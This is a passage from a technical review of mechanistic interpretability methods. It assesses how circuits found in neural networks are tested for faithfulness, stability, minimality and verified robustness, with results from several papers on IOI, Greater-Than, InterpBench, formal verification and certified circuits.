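A circuit should also do better than a random one of the same size, or the search has found nothing useful. Passing this test shows only that the search did better than chance, and how much that is worth depends on how researchers build the random circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits, and each beat 100 random sets of edges. But the edges in those sets did not have to connect to one another, and disconnected edges are easy to beat.

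Shi and colleagues used a stricter test, building random circuits from complete paths between input and output and then making them larger. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the full model. This test is easier to pass than it sounds, because a random circuit that leaves out a tenth of the model will usually lack something the task needs.

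They also used random paths to look for unnecessary edges. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the path's edges, and recorded how much the score changed. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the score typically changes when a useless edge is removed. If removing one of the circuit's own edges has no larger effect, that edge is probably unnecessary too. About half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit could be removed without much effect on faithfulness.

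The table gives the results of the three strict tests. The induction circuit continues repeated sequences in a small transformer.

| Circuit | Equivalent to the model | Nothing relevant left outside | No unnecessary edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion and Reverse (tracr) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

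Passing any of these tests means only that the data did not reveal a problem, and a circuit is more likely to pass when there are few examples. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the first two tests miss a real difference, so the failures are more informative than the passes.

### The worst inputs

Anyone who relies on a circuit needs to know which inputs it fails on. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which a circuit's output differs most from the full model's. In one version, they sampled a million pairs of clean and corrupted inputs, paired as in the original datasets, and ranked them by KL divergence.

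The divergence for the worst IOI pair was 15.47 standard deviations from the mean, and for the worst Docstring pair it was 9.97. If the divergences followed a bell curve, the most extreme of a million would be about five standard deviations from the mean. The worst IOI sentences look ordinary, and the model completes them correctly, but the circuit gives high probability to the wrong name in the sentence or to a name from the corrupted sentence. The Greater-Than circuit did much better. Even on its ten worst inputs, its most likely answers were all valid years.

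Greater-Than thus passes this test although it fails all three of Shi and colleagues' tests. The results are compatible, because a circuit can carry many useless edges, and differ slightly from the model all the time, without ever giving a wrong year. A failure on a single ordinary sentence proves that the circuit is incomplete as an account of the task. A pass is weaker evidence, since a search through samples can miss bad inputs. (The next section describes proofs that cover every input in a region.)

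### Networks with a known circuit

The tests so far all judge a circuit by its effects. To check the circuit itself, researchers need a network whose circuit they already know. Compiled tracr models provide this, but most of their weights are zero, unlike those of a trained network. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to each contain a chosen circuit. 85 of them carry out tracr programs, and one performs a simplified version of IOI.

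They first assign each step of the program to particular heads or MLPs in the transformer. Training then penalises three things:

1. The transformer gives a wrong answer on an ordinary input.
2. The transformer and the program disagree after an exchange. For an exchange, both run on one input, but one step of the program, and the matching part of the transformer, take the value they would have on another input.
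3. The output changes when a part of the transformer with no assigned step takes its value from another input.

Gupta and colleagues added the third penalty. Without it, a transformer can satisfy the first two while parts outside the intended circuit still affect the answer. They trained the 16 main models until each one passed every exchange in the validation data, and the resulting weights look much more like those of ordinary transformers than tracr's do.

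On these models, ACDC clearly outperformed node-level subnetwork probing, a comparison that the hand-found circuits had left unsettled. EAP-IG was a strong competitor to ACDC, and plain EAP did poorly. A method that fails on these models misses mechanisms in small, simple networks, which is a good reason to distrust it elsewhere. Passing is weaker evidence, because each model does only one task and has few features, so it has little of the superposition that complicates larger models. The training also discourages backup routes, one of the main reasons searches go wrong in GPT-2.

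### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

For ordinary models, researchers usually choose between circuits by their faithfulness. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the more faithful circuit is the better one. They ran four search methods with 30 random seeds each on IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and an acronym task, and compared circuits of equal size from the same method. They measured faithfulness by the KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts. For most tasks, they judged a circuit better if it more often gave the full model's answer, including its mistakes, on 100 other prompts. For Greater-Than, they counted valid years instead.

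The table shows how often the worse circuit scored better on faithfulness. The figures in brackets are the average loss on the second measure in those cases, in percentage points. Edge-SP learns a mask over the edges.

| Method | Values from another prompt | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
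| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The first column matters most because the second measure always used values from another prompt, so misranking there cannot come from a change of patching method. But the losses are only one or two points on a test of 100 prompts, so some reversals probably reflect chance differences between the two sets of prompts. The two measures can also legitimately disagree, because a small shift in probabilities can change the top answer while a larger one leaves it unchanged. The result is a good reason to treat circuits with similar faithfulness as tied, but it is weaker evidence that relying on faithfulness leads researchers to choose bad circuits.

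Losses are larger when the patching methods differ. In a separate experiment without any search, Geng and colleagues swapped some edges of known circuits for others. With zeros as replacement values, the worse of two altered Greater-Than circuits ranked higher on faithfulness in 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points. On one InterpBench task, an altered circuit ranked above the true one in 71.7% of comparisons with zeros and in none with averages. Gupta and colleagues trained these models so that parts outside the circuit must not vary with the input, but those parts can still contribute a constant. Zeros remove that constant, which may explain the result.

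Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to the unusual signals that a circuit receives when everything around it is patched. To test this, they took 100 pairs that faithfulness had misranked on both sets of prompts and restored some of the patched connections to their normal values. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs. However, they tried up to 50 sets of connections for each pair and needed only one to work, so the result would be easier to interpret with a count of how often the same procedure reverses a correct ranking.

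### Accuracy on a single class

Image circuits can also score well without distinguishing between classes. Żukowska and colleagues score a zebra circuit by the share of zebra photographs it classifies as zebras. A circuit that classified every picture as a zebra would therefore score 100%, despite being wrong about every other class.

For the same reason, a circuit can outscore the full model. Suppose the model misclassifies 10 of 100 zebras as horses. A circuit without the edges that raise the score for "horse" might classify all 100 correctly, even though it is worse at telling the two animals apart. Scoring the circuit by its agreement with the model's own answers, as in Geng and colleagues' test, removes the reward for correcting the model's mistakes. But if all the test pictures show zebras, this score does not reveal whether the circuit would also label other animals as zebras.

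Vi-CD's patching rules out the most extreme case, a circuit that always outputs "zebra". If the clean picture also has no zebra, the clean and corrupted runs are identical, so the circuit gives the full model's answer, which is presumably not "zebra". But the circuit could still output "zebra" whenever any object fills the gap. A simple check would be to run it on photographs of horses, each paired with its own inpainted background, and count how often it outputs "zebra".

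The merged two-class circuits are somewhat reassuring, because a circuit that always gave the same answer would get at most one of the two classes right. They succeeded with all 1,000 ImageNet labels as possible answers, which suggests that merged circuits can tell the two classes apart, but not that each original circuit can do so alone. Circuits that always give the same answer are less of a concern in text tasks, because the correct name or year changes from one sentence to the next.

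### Running the same search again

If a circuit describes the model, a second search with new examples should find mostly the same edges. Żukowska and colleagues ran Vi-CD 20 times per class, each time with a different set of 128 photographs. Pairs of circuits for the same class had an overlap (IoU) of 0.6 to 0.8. For two circuits of equal size, this means each shares 75% to 89% of its edges with the other. With all classes pooled, 34.5% of the edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs, and edges from attention heads were the least stable.

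Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy, meaning that several overlapping sets of edges can do the same job. Their results also suggest sampling error, because the overlap rose steadily as they increased the number of photographs from 8 to 128. Repeating the search on the same photographs with the edges in a different order would help separate the two causes, since any remaining variation could not come from the sample.

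*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* treats the problem as one of statistics, and examines how much EAP-IG's circuits vary under changes such as paraphrased prompts. An edge's score is an average over a sample of inputs, so it comes with an error, and gradient-based scores vary a lot from one input to another. A cutoff then turns small differences in scores into edges that are either in or out. The paper notes that researchers seldom report any uncertainty about the result. Running the search several times and reporting how often each edge appears would be an easy improvement. (A later section describes circuits with guaranteed stability.)

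### One mechanism or several

Circuits also differ when researchers deliberately change the inputs, and two studies from 2026 interpret this in opposite ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words in a task were. Each input contains a sequence such as A B C D, then other words, then A B C, and the correct output is D. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, with words from four frequency bands and a mixed control.

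Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and some edges appeared for only one band. When the researchers added these edges to the edges common to all bands, accuracy on other bands improved 81% to 97% as much as on the edges' own band, which suggests that the edges were not specialised for rare or common words. In models with more than 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that the different circuits use the same mechanism.

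In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) argue that one circuit can hide several mechanisms. They mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. One therefore could not tell from the mixed circuit's high faithfulness that the data combined two unrelated tasks.

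They then looked for the same thing within single tasks by changing the sentence structure, difficulty or kind of names. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for finding the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that question but only 0.27 on the question about the eighth object.

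The 86 one-way pairs fit either interpretation. Bayat Makou and colleagues found the same pattern in Pythia-1.4B, where circuits for rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits for common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. They attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. Rai and colleagues kept 5% of the edges in every circuit, so size cannot explain their result directly, but a harder variant might still need more of the same mechanism. The main evidence for separate mechanisms within a task is therefore the seven pairs that failed both ways.

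Rai and colleagues also tried grouping examples automatically by their EAP-IG scores and finding a circuit for each group. The grouping largely separated the two variants in all seven pairs. In four pairs, different circuits clearly covered different variants, compared with two pairs when they split the examples at random. For the other pairs, the grouping was not consistently better than a random split. The method is useful for finding candidates for separate mechanisms, but not for confirming them.

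The two studies may both be right, since changing the frequency of words is a smaller change than asking about a different position in a list. For any particular pair of variants, the following results would favour separate mechanisms:

- Circuits from repeated searches on one variant work for each other, while circuits from different variants do not, whatever size the researcher chooses. Rai and colleagues allowed for chance in the test prompts, but this does not cover variation between searches.
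- Edges found for only one variant improve only that variant when added to the shared edges.
- Removing those edges from the full model harms only that variant. If it harms neither, backup routes may be responsible.
- Swapping intermediate values between the variants breaks the computation.

The opposite results would favour a single mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues have shown that tests of this kind can detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these, removing components confirmed that the two rules used different parts, and the circuits differed in both structure and function. Rai and colleagues' seven pairs have not been checked this way. It would be best to repeat the search with ACDC as well, because on the copying task EAP-IG recovered only 2% to 15% of the larger models' accuracy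 at circuit sizes where ACDC recovered 79% to 99%.

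## Proving that a circuit holds for every input in a region

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for a circuit's worst inputs but could only rank the ones they had sampled. Neural network verification covers all of the infinitely many inputs in a region at once. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a property of the output. It proves that the property holds throughout the region, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time.

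Many verifiers compute lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1 and the output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the output cannot exceed 2. This bound is loose because the two terms are never positive together. If the verifier splits the region at x = 0, one term is zero in each half and the bound drops to 1, the true maximum. Every neuron that can switch on or off within the region may need such a split, and each split can double the work, so exact proofs become slow as networks grow.

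*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, to search for circuits in image networks. Like ACDC, the search removes parts one at a time, but it removes a part only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit stays close to the full model.

### Robustness to inputs and to patching

Let x be a reference image, f_G the full model, and f_C the circuit with everything outside it held at fixed values (zero, in the experiments). The circuit is input-robust if

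|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every image z within ε of x.

Here ε is the most that any one pixel may change, and δ is the largest gap allowed between the two outputs.

Patching robustness keeps the image fixed and varies the parts outside the circuit. Let α be a set of values that those parts take together when the full model runs on some image within ε of x. The circuit is patching-robust if

|f_C(x; α) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ for every such α,

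where f_C(x; α) is the circuit's output on x when the parts outside it have the values α. With several reference images, each condition must hold for all of them.

Hadad and colleagues introduce patching robustness to answer the objection that any single replacement value, such as zero or an average, is arbitrary. But their replacement values come from images almost identical to x. As ε shrinks to zero, the removed parts keep their ordinary values, so even a circuit with no parts would pass. Patching robustness over a small region therefore tests only whether small changes in the rest of the network matter. This is a weaker test than patching with a corrupted input, which checks whether the circuit can work without the information in the rest of the network.

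### One network for the model and the circuit

Both definitions compare two networks, but verifiers normally check only one, so Hadad and colleagues build a larger network that contains the full model and a copy restricted to the circuit. To check input robustness, they feed the same image z to both, and the verifier searches the region for a z that makes their outputs differ by more than δ. If the verifier proves that no such image exists, the circuit is input-robust.

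To check patching robustness, the full model receives z and the copy receives x. Extra connections carry the values of the removed parts from the full model into the copy, so the verifier checks only combinations of values that the model can produce. The verifier then compares the copy's output with f_G(x), which is calculated beforehand. A version with three branches checks both properties together.

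### What the verified search found

The experiments use four small networks. One recognises handwritten digits (MNIST), one classifies small photographs (CIFAR-10), one recognises German traffic signs (GTSRB), and one predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft from runway pictures (TaxiNet). The nodes are neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters in the others. For each circuit, Hadad and colleagues took three images, all from the same class except for TaxiNet, which has no classes, and ran two searches. The sampling search checked the outputs on those three images only, while the verified search covered every image within ε of them.

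| Dataset | Nodes in network | ε | δ | Circuit size, sampled | Circuit size, verified | Sampled circuits that were robust | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 0.01 | 2 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.015 | 2 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 | 0.001 | 5 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

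Every verified circuit was robust, as the method guarantees. The sampling search took less than a second. The verified circuits were only slightly larger than the sampled ones and mostly contained them. On MNIST, they added about four neurons to the sampled circuit on average and left out fewer than one of its neurons.

This is convincing evidence that agreement on a few images does little to predict agreement on nearby images. But the comparison of search methods is unfair, because the sampling search used no perturbed images. A search that also tested each circuit on perturbed images, especially ones chosen to make it fail, might have found much more robust circuits with far less computation, though without a proof.

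Robustness results also depend on the criterion used. In the three classification tasks, δ limits only the change in the score for the correct class. A circuit can fail this test and still classify every image correctly, or pass it and give the wrong answer because another class's score has risen. Hadad and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with a criterion closer to the classification decision, requiring the correct class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. Under that criterion, 73.0% of the sampled circuits were robust. The sampled circuits averaged 5.2 neurons, compared with 12.0 for the verified circuits.

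Larger regions make the guarantee more useful but the circuits less useful, because the circuits have to include more of the network. When ε, which sets the region's size, rose from 0.01 to 0.05 for MNIST, none of the sampled circuits were robust, and the verified circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the network's 34 neurons.

For patching robustness, the researchers compared the verified search with searches that replaced removed parts with zeros or averages.

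| Dataset | Zeros: size | Zeros: robust | Averages: size | Averages: robust | Verified: size | Verified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20.0 | 58.0% | 19.2 | 55.7% | 17.0 | 12 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1 | 46.4% | 64.1 | 33.3% | 65.6 | 90 minutes |
| GTSRB | 32.6 | 38.0% | 33.4 | 40.5% | 34.3 | 48 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 57.1% | 5.4 | 63.3% | 5.4 | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits were again robust. On MNIST they were also smaller, probably because values from nearby images disturb the network less than zeros do. On CIFAR-10, where δ was only 0.1, all three searches kept about 90% of the filters, which hardly narrows down where the computation happens.

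The percentages leave out cases that the verifier could not settle in time. These made up at most 5% of cases for input robustness but 31% for patching on CIFAR-10, so the true figure for zeros there could be anywhere from 32% to 63%.

### Four strengths of minimality

Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that works, but "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its six nodes are

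v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, and v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0.

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network outputs the XOR of all six nodes. Since v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and v₆ is always 0, the output equals x₂. A circuit counts as faithful here if it gives x₂ for all four possible inputs.

| Strength | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example | What it still allows |
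|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular node breaks it | All six nodes | v₆ does nothing |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | Removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which works |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it works | v₂, v₄ | A smaller circuit, v₁, exists elsewhere |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit anywhere works | v₁ | Nothing smaller |

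(The paper's own example of a quasi-minimal circuit is v₁ to v₅. That circuit is in fact locally minimal too, because removing any one of the five changes the output, so the table uses the whole network.)

Weaker minimality guarantees take fewer checks. A binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit by removing a large block of nodes, then trying a larger or smaller block depending on the result. It needs about six checks for 34 nodes. Greedy removal checks each node once. Repeating the pass until no more nodes can be removed guarantees a locally minimal circuit, but the number of checks can grow with the square of the number of nodes.

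On the toy network, even repeated greedy removal stops with five nodes when one would be enough. It can remove v₆, but removing any one of the remaining nodes then breaks the circuit. The order in which it tests the nodes makes no difference.

### When greedy removal is enough

Greedy removal fails there because adding a node can break a working circuit. The circuit v₁ gives the right output, but adding v₂ changes the output to x₁ ⊕ x₂. Hadad and colleagues call a test of faithfulness monotonic if adding nodes to a circuit that passes never makes it fail.

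With a monotonic test, a single greedy pass always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose it ended at a circuit C that contained a smaller faithful circuit C′. Pick a node in C but not in C′. When the search tested that node, the circuit without it still contained all of C′, so that circuit was faithful by monotonicity. The search would then have removed the node, which contradicts the node being in C.

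The researchers also give a condition under which the test is monotonic. The circuit must be input-robust and patching-robust at the same time, and the region that supplies the patching values must include the region of inputs. The network's reachable values must also be "closed under concatenation". This means that if some nodes take certain values on one image in the region and other nodes take certain values on another, then some image in the region must produce both sets of values together.

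Taken literally, this last condition fails whenever a later layer varies at all within the region. Each layer's values are determined by those of the layers before it, so an early layer's values from one image cannot occur with different later values from another. Hadad and colleagues do not check the condition in their experiments. The test may still be monotonic in practice, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but the theorem does not establish that their circuits are subset-minimal.

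### Smallest circuits and hitting sets

A subset-minimal circuit can still be much larger than the smallest one. To look for the smallest, Hadad and colleagues search for groups of nodes that the model cannot lose together, which they call blocking sets. In the earlier example of a node that outputs the larger of two signals, a and b, removing either signal alone does no harm but removing both does, so a and b form a blocking set.

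If the test is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain at least one node from every blocking set. Otherwise, removing some blocking set would leave the circuit intact, and the remaining model, which contains the circuit, would still pass the test. Conversely, any circuit with a node from every blocking set is faithful. The smallest faithful circuit is therefore the smallest set of nodes that includes at least one from every blocking set, known as a minimum hitting set. For example, if the blocking sets were {c}, {a, b} and {b, d}, the smallest faithful circuit would be {b, c}.

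The algorithm checks single nodes first, then pairs, then groups of three, and records as blocking sets those whose removal breaks the model. The checks are independent, so many can run in parallel. After each round, an existing solver finds a minimum hitting set for the blocking sets recorded so far. If the verifier can prove that this hitting set is a faithful circuit, then no faithful circuit is smaller. If it can't, the hitting set's size is still a lower bound on the size of the smallest faithful circuit, because finding more blocking sets can't make the minimum hitting set smaller.

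Hadad and colleagues tried this on 50 MNIST images, checking only groups of up to three neurons. With 34 neurons, there are 6,579 such groups. No greedy circuit was smaller than the bound, and some matched it. Some of the hitting sets also passed verification as circuits. Both results fit the theory, but the claim that these circuits are the smallest possible again depends on monotonicity. In one run, the search removed every neuron and the empty circuit still passed. The researchers excluded that case, but it shows that the test can be very easy to pass when the patching values come from nearby images.

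### Which circuit questions are hard

Better software would speed up each check, but some circuit questions are hard for any algorithm. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) classifies many circuit questions by how hard they are to solve for multi-layer perceptrons, with single neurons as nodes. It separates local questions, about a given input or a finite set of inputs, from global ones, about every possible input.

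An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Computer scientists treat this rate of growth as manageable. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time, but no known algorithm always finds one that fast.

| Question | Given inputs | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a circuit of at most u neurons that reproduces the output by itself? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, a harder class |
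| Find any subset-minimal circuit, whatever its size | Open | Open |
| Find any quasi-minimal circuit | Polynomial time | Open |
| Can patching at most k neurons from another run produce that run's output? | NP-complete | At least as hard as NP-complete problems |

The global version of the question in the top row is harder because even checking a proposed circuit means searching all inputs for one on which it fails. The problem is still hard for shallow networks. Under the usual assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a circuit that exceeds the smallest one by at most a fixed number of neurons.

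Adolfi and colleagues apply this to ACDC, which runs in polynomial time. It is therefore unlikely to solve the minimal-circuit problems they prove hard, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. They think this helps explain why ACDC's circuits sometimes look good but contain unnecessary parts. This is plausible, though quasi-minimality is a low standard, since even the full six-node XOR network meets it.

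These results describe the worst case. A trained network may have structure that makes its circuits easier to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. They also suggest converting the NP-complete questions into forms for which good solvers exist, much as Hadad and colleagues do with hitting sets. For proofs over a region, however, a search that needs few checks can still be slow, because each check is itself a verification problem and exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard.

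### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Unlike the verified search, the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an understanding of what the network's parts do to prove that a whole model is accurate. The researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLPs, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average the models were right 99.92% of the time.

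In these models, the head gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies what it attends to. A number that is five larger than another therefore receives roughly 480 times as much attention, and the copied output is almost entirely the maximum.

One can prove a model's exact accuracy without analyzing its structure, by running it on all 16.8 million sequences. Gross and colleagues found a shorter proof that does use the structure. The head's output is a weighted average, so if the model is right on certain simpler sequences, it must also be right on the sequence they were derived from. The simpler sequences contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. This reduces the number of cases from 64⁴ to roughly 64³. Even shorter proofs use the mechanism itself, for instance by treating attention as if it depended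 only on the size of each number.

The proof must use the worst possible value for anything the explanation leaves out. This resembles patching, but with the most harmful replacement available. The table shows the accuracy guaranteed by some of the 102 kinds of proof, averaged over the models.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
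| At most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Mechanism used to avoid going through all such triples | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Attention and the direct path from input to output simplified further | 28.3% | 2²¹ |

The 95.3% proof is the most impressive of these, as it takes about a four-millionth of the computation needed to run the model on every input. The weaker guarantees are due to proofs that leave out more detail, not to less accurate models. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for models whose attention fitted the simplified description more closely. The strength of a proof's guarantee can therefore be used to grade an explanation, and unlike a faithfulness score, it doesn't depend on a sample of inputs.

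Small errors are the main obstacle to shortening such proofs. The attention weights are the product of several matrices, and Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each matrix separately. When they assumed that the resulting errors combined in the worst way, the guarantee became worthless, even though the pattern that favours large numbers is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern in the weights. The errors mostly do not combine this way, but nobody had a short argument to show why. A model with many layers would have many more such errors.

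### Proofs about transformers

Neither approach has been applied to an ordinary language model. Tan and colleagues attribute this to verification and proof techniques being hard to scale to modern transformers. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and it uses exponentials, while layer normalisation uses division and square roots. Exact verifiers work best on piecewise-linear operations, and none of these are piecewise linear.

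Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, got around this by changing the model. The starting network was the size of GPT-2 Small but used simpler attention and activation functions. Somani removed its normalisation, then looked for circuits that choose the right closing quotation mark or bracket. Ordinary searches came close to perfect agreement but rarely reached it. For brackets, the first two circuits got 247 and 255 of 256 new prompts right. A third got all 512 of its new prompts right, but it had 340 edges and included all 144 attention heads. The 17-edge circuit for quotation marks missed one prompt in 512.

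Somani then replaced two of the heads in the quotation circuit with short programs and retrained only the weights attached to those programs. The resulting circuit has three edges and chooses the right mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. Each edge is necessary, in that removing it changes the answer on 640 of the prompts, so the circuit is locally minimal in the sense above. The proof also covers a continuous region around the final value of the residual stream. There the choice between the marks depends on a simple weighted sum, so the largest safe change to each number in the stream is

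radius = m / ‖u − u′‖₁,

where m is the right mark's lead and the denominator adds up the absolute differences between the two marks' output weights. The smallest radius on the list was 0.015.

This is a proof at the scale of GPT-2 Small, but the claim it proves is narrow. As Somani acknowledges, running the 1,280 prompts would be enough to check whether the circuit agrees with the right answer on them. The continuous region begins only after the circuit's computation is finished. The model also has other ways of solving the task. Before the programs replaced two of its heads, it still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly with both heads disabled.

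*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) proves that removing a component eliminates one skill and preserves another for every input in a region. It also shows that testing a finite set of inputs cannot establish this, because for any such set, one can construct a network with an output that rises above zero only in a narrow gap between the tests. One such network passed at all 40,401 points of a grid, although the skill meant to be removed survived in a band 0.0006 wide. The theorem covers any fixed procedure that only observes outputs, even one that chooses each test based on earlier results, but not random testing or methods that inspect the weights. Ordinary training produced similar cases in 3 of 160 tiny networks with four or five inputs.

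The solver needed 230 seconds for an exact proof on a simplified transformer with one head, six tokens and eight numbers per token, and it exceeded the 300-second limit with 12 numbers per token. Uddin and colleagues then switched to bounds that are always valid but may be loose, which let them handle a two-layer transformer with standard attention and normalisation. They could not find a separate circuit of heads and MLPs for the skill in that model, so they blocked attention at certain positions instead. They proved that the skill stayed absent when each number in the token embeddings changed by up to 0.0091. The smallest change an attack needed to restore the skill was about 0.03, so the true limit lies between these two values.

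Regions like this are less meaningful for text than for images. Changing every pixel slightly gives another photograph that a camera might have taken, but the points between two token embeddings don't correspond to any words. In the two-layer transformer, swapping a single token moved its embedding about 324 times as far as the proof covers, so the region around a sentence contained no other sentence.

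## Guaranteeing that a circuit survives changes to its examples

The verified circuits of Hadad and colleagues match the model on every image close to the ones the search used, but a different set of images might have led to a different circuit, as happened when Żukowska and colleagues repeated their searches. To guard against this, *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) wraps an existing search method in a voting procedure and proves that a limited number of changes to the examples cannot reverse the vote.

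### Randomized smoothing

The proof builds on work to protect image classifiers against tiny, deliberately misleading changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to a picture many times, classify each noisy copy and output the most common answer. A slight change to the picture barely affects which noisy copies are likely, so it can shift the votes only slightly. If the winning class has a share q of the votes, and q is more than half, no change smaller than

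radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(q)

can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and q = 0.977, the radius is about 1, enough to change one pixel value completely or 100 of them by a tenth of their range.

Smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size. In 2019, exact verifiers could handle at most about 100,000 activations, while Cohen and colleagues obtained guarantees for full-size ImageNet classifiers. But the guarantee applies to the voting classifier, not the original one. It also holds only with high probability, because the vote shares are estimates from a sample.

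*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) adapted the idea to sequences, such as the bytes of a program that a malware detector examines. The method deletes random parts of the sequence instead of adding noise. For 91% of test files, the detector was right and provably stayed right after any change of up to 128 bytes. Anani and colleagues treat a set of examples as such a sequence, and the search for a circuit as the classifier.

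### Deleting examples and counting votes

Their procedure has five steps.

1. Take the examples, such as 50 photographs of one class, and delete each with probability p. If p is 0.6, about 20 remain.
2. Run a search method on the remaining examples and record which parts of the network it chooses. The parts can be neurons or edges.
3. Repeat this with new random deletions, 1,000 times in the experiments.
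4. Count how often the search chose each part.
5. Keep a part if its probability of being chosen is above a threshold τ. Rule it out if its probability of being left out is above τ. Otherwise, abstain.

The circuit contains only the parts kept in step 5. That step uses a statistical test because the true probabilities are unknown, and it corrects for the number of parts tested. ResNet-101 has 3,840 candidate neurons in this setup, so each test's error probability is limited to 0.001/3,840. This keeps the chance of one or more wrong decisions to at most 0.1%.

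### What one edit means

An edit adds an example, removes one, or replaces one with anything else. The guarantee covers up to r edits, where

r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. For images, Anani and colleagues use τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6. This gives log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, so r = 1.

To see why, suppose the search chose a neuron in 95% of runs, and someone then replaces one photograph. The procedure deletes the new photograph in 60% of runs, and these match runs on the original set in which the old photograph was deleted. At worst, all the runs that rejected the neuron, 5% of the total, were among them. The neuron is therefore still chosen in at least 60% − 5% = 55% of runs, even if every run that includes the new photograph rejects it. After two replacements, only 0.6² = 36% of runs delete both new photographs, so the guaranteed share falls to 36% − 5% = 31%,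 which is no longer a majority.

The same reasoning about random deletions also covers the other two kinds of edit. Adding a photograph leaves at least 57% in favour, and removing one leaves at least 92%.

This argument guarantees that the majority decision stays the same, but not that it still meets the 95% threshold. After one edit, the share of runs that choose a neuron could drop from 95% to 55%, and a new run of the whole procedure would then abstain on it. The share for a neuron on which the procedure had abstained could also rise above the threshold. The proof by Anani and colleagues shows that most runs will still choose the parts that were kept and leave out the parts that were ruled out, which is weaker than their claim that the certified circuit remains unchanged.

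### Larger radii

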